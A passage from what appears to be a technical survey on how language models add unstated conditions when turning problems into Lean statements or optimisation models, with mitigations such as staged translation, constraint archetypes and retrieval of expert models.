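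A complete ban on unstated conditions would also exclude sensible ones, such as a visit to each address on a delivery round. It might be better to ask the model to list every condition it used that the text does not state, with a reason for each, and let the user delete the wrong ones. A user would probably spot "the purchaser visits every market" at once. The list would still omit any added condition that the model failed to identify.

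### Putting the template in plain view

A system can also interpret the problem and write the code in separate steps. Hirtz and colleagues report the clearest measured effect on unsupported additions, though they studied added answers, not template conditions. Many competition problems ask for a value, and a model that translates them into Lean often puts a particular value into the theorem. When no solution was supplied, a model given a single prompt did this in 72.6% of the statements of such problems that compiled. Splitting the translation into four stages reduced the figure to 1.0%. The first stage restates the question as a claim that a suitable value exists, and its instructions forbid working out the answer. That restriction may account for much of the improvement.

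For optimisation problems, a *canonical intermediate representation* describes each rule by a constraint archetype, a general pattern such as a capacity limit or a balance of flow, before any code is written. This could help a reviewer, who can compare each archetype with the sentence it came from. But an archetype is itself a small template with its own usual conditions. If the nearest pattern for a shopping trip is "visit each location once", the representation would bring in the condition it should expose. A useful set of archetypes would need to include optional visits and a way to mark a rule that fits no pattern.

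*CP-Model-Zoo* retrieves expert-written models based on a user's description, so the user can see which known problem the system matched and compare its constraints with the text. If a description of the shopping trip retrieves a travelling salesman model, the user can see that the model requires visiting every city. The user has to make this comparison before running the model, because even a flawless expert model may solve a different problem from the one described.
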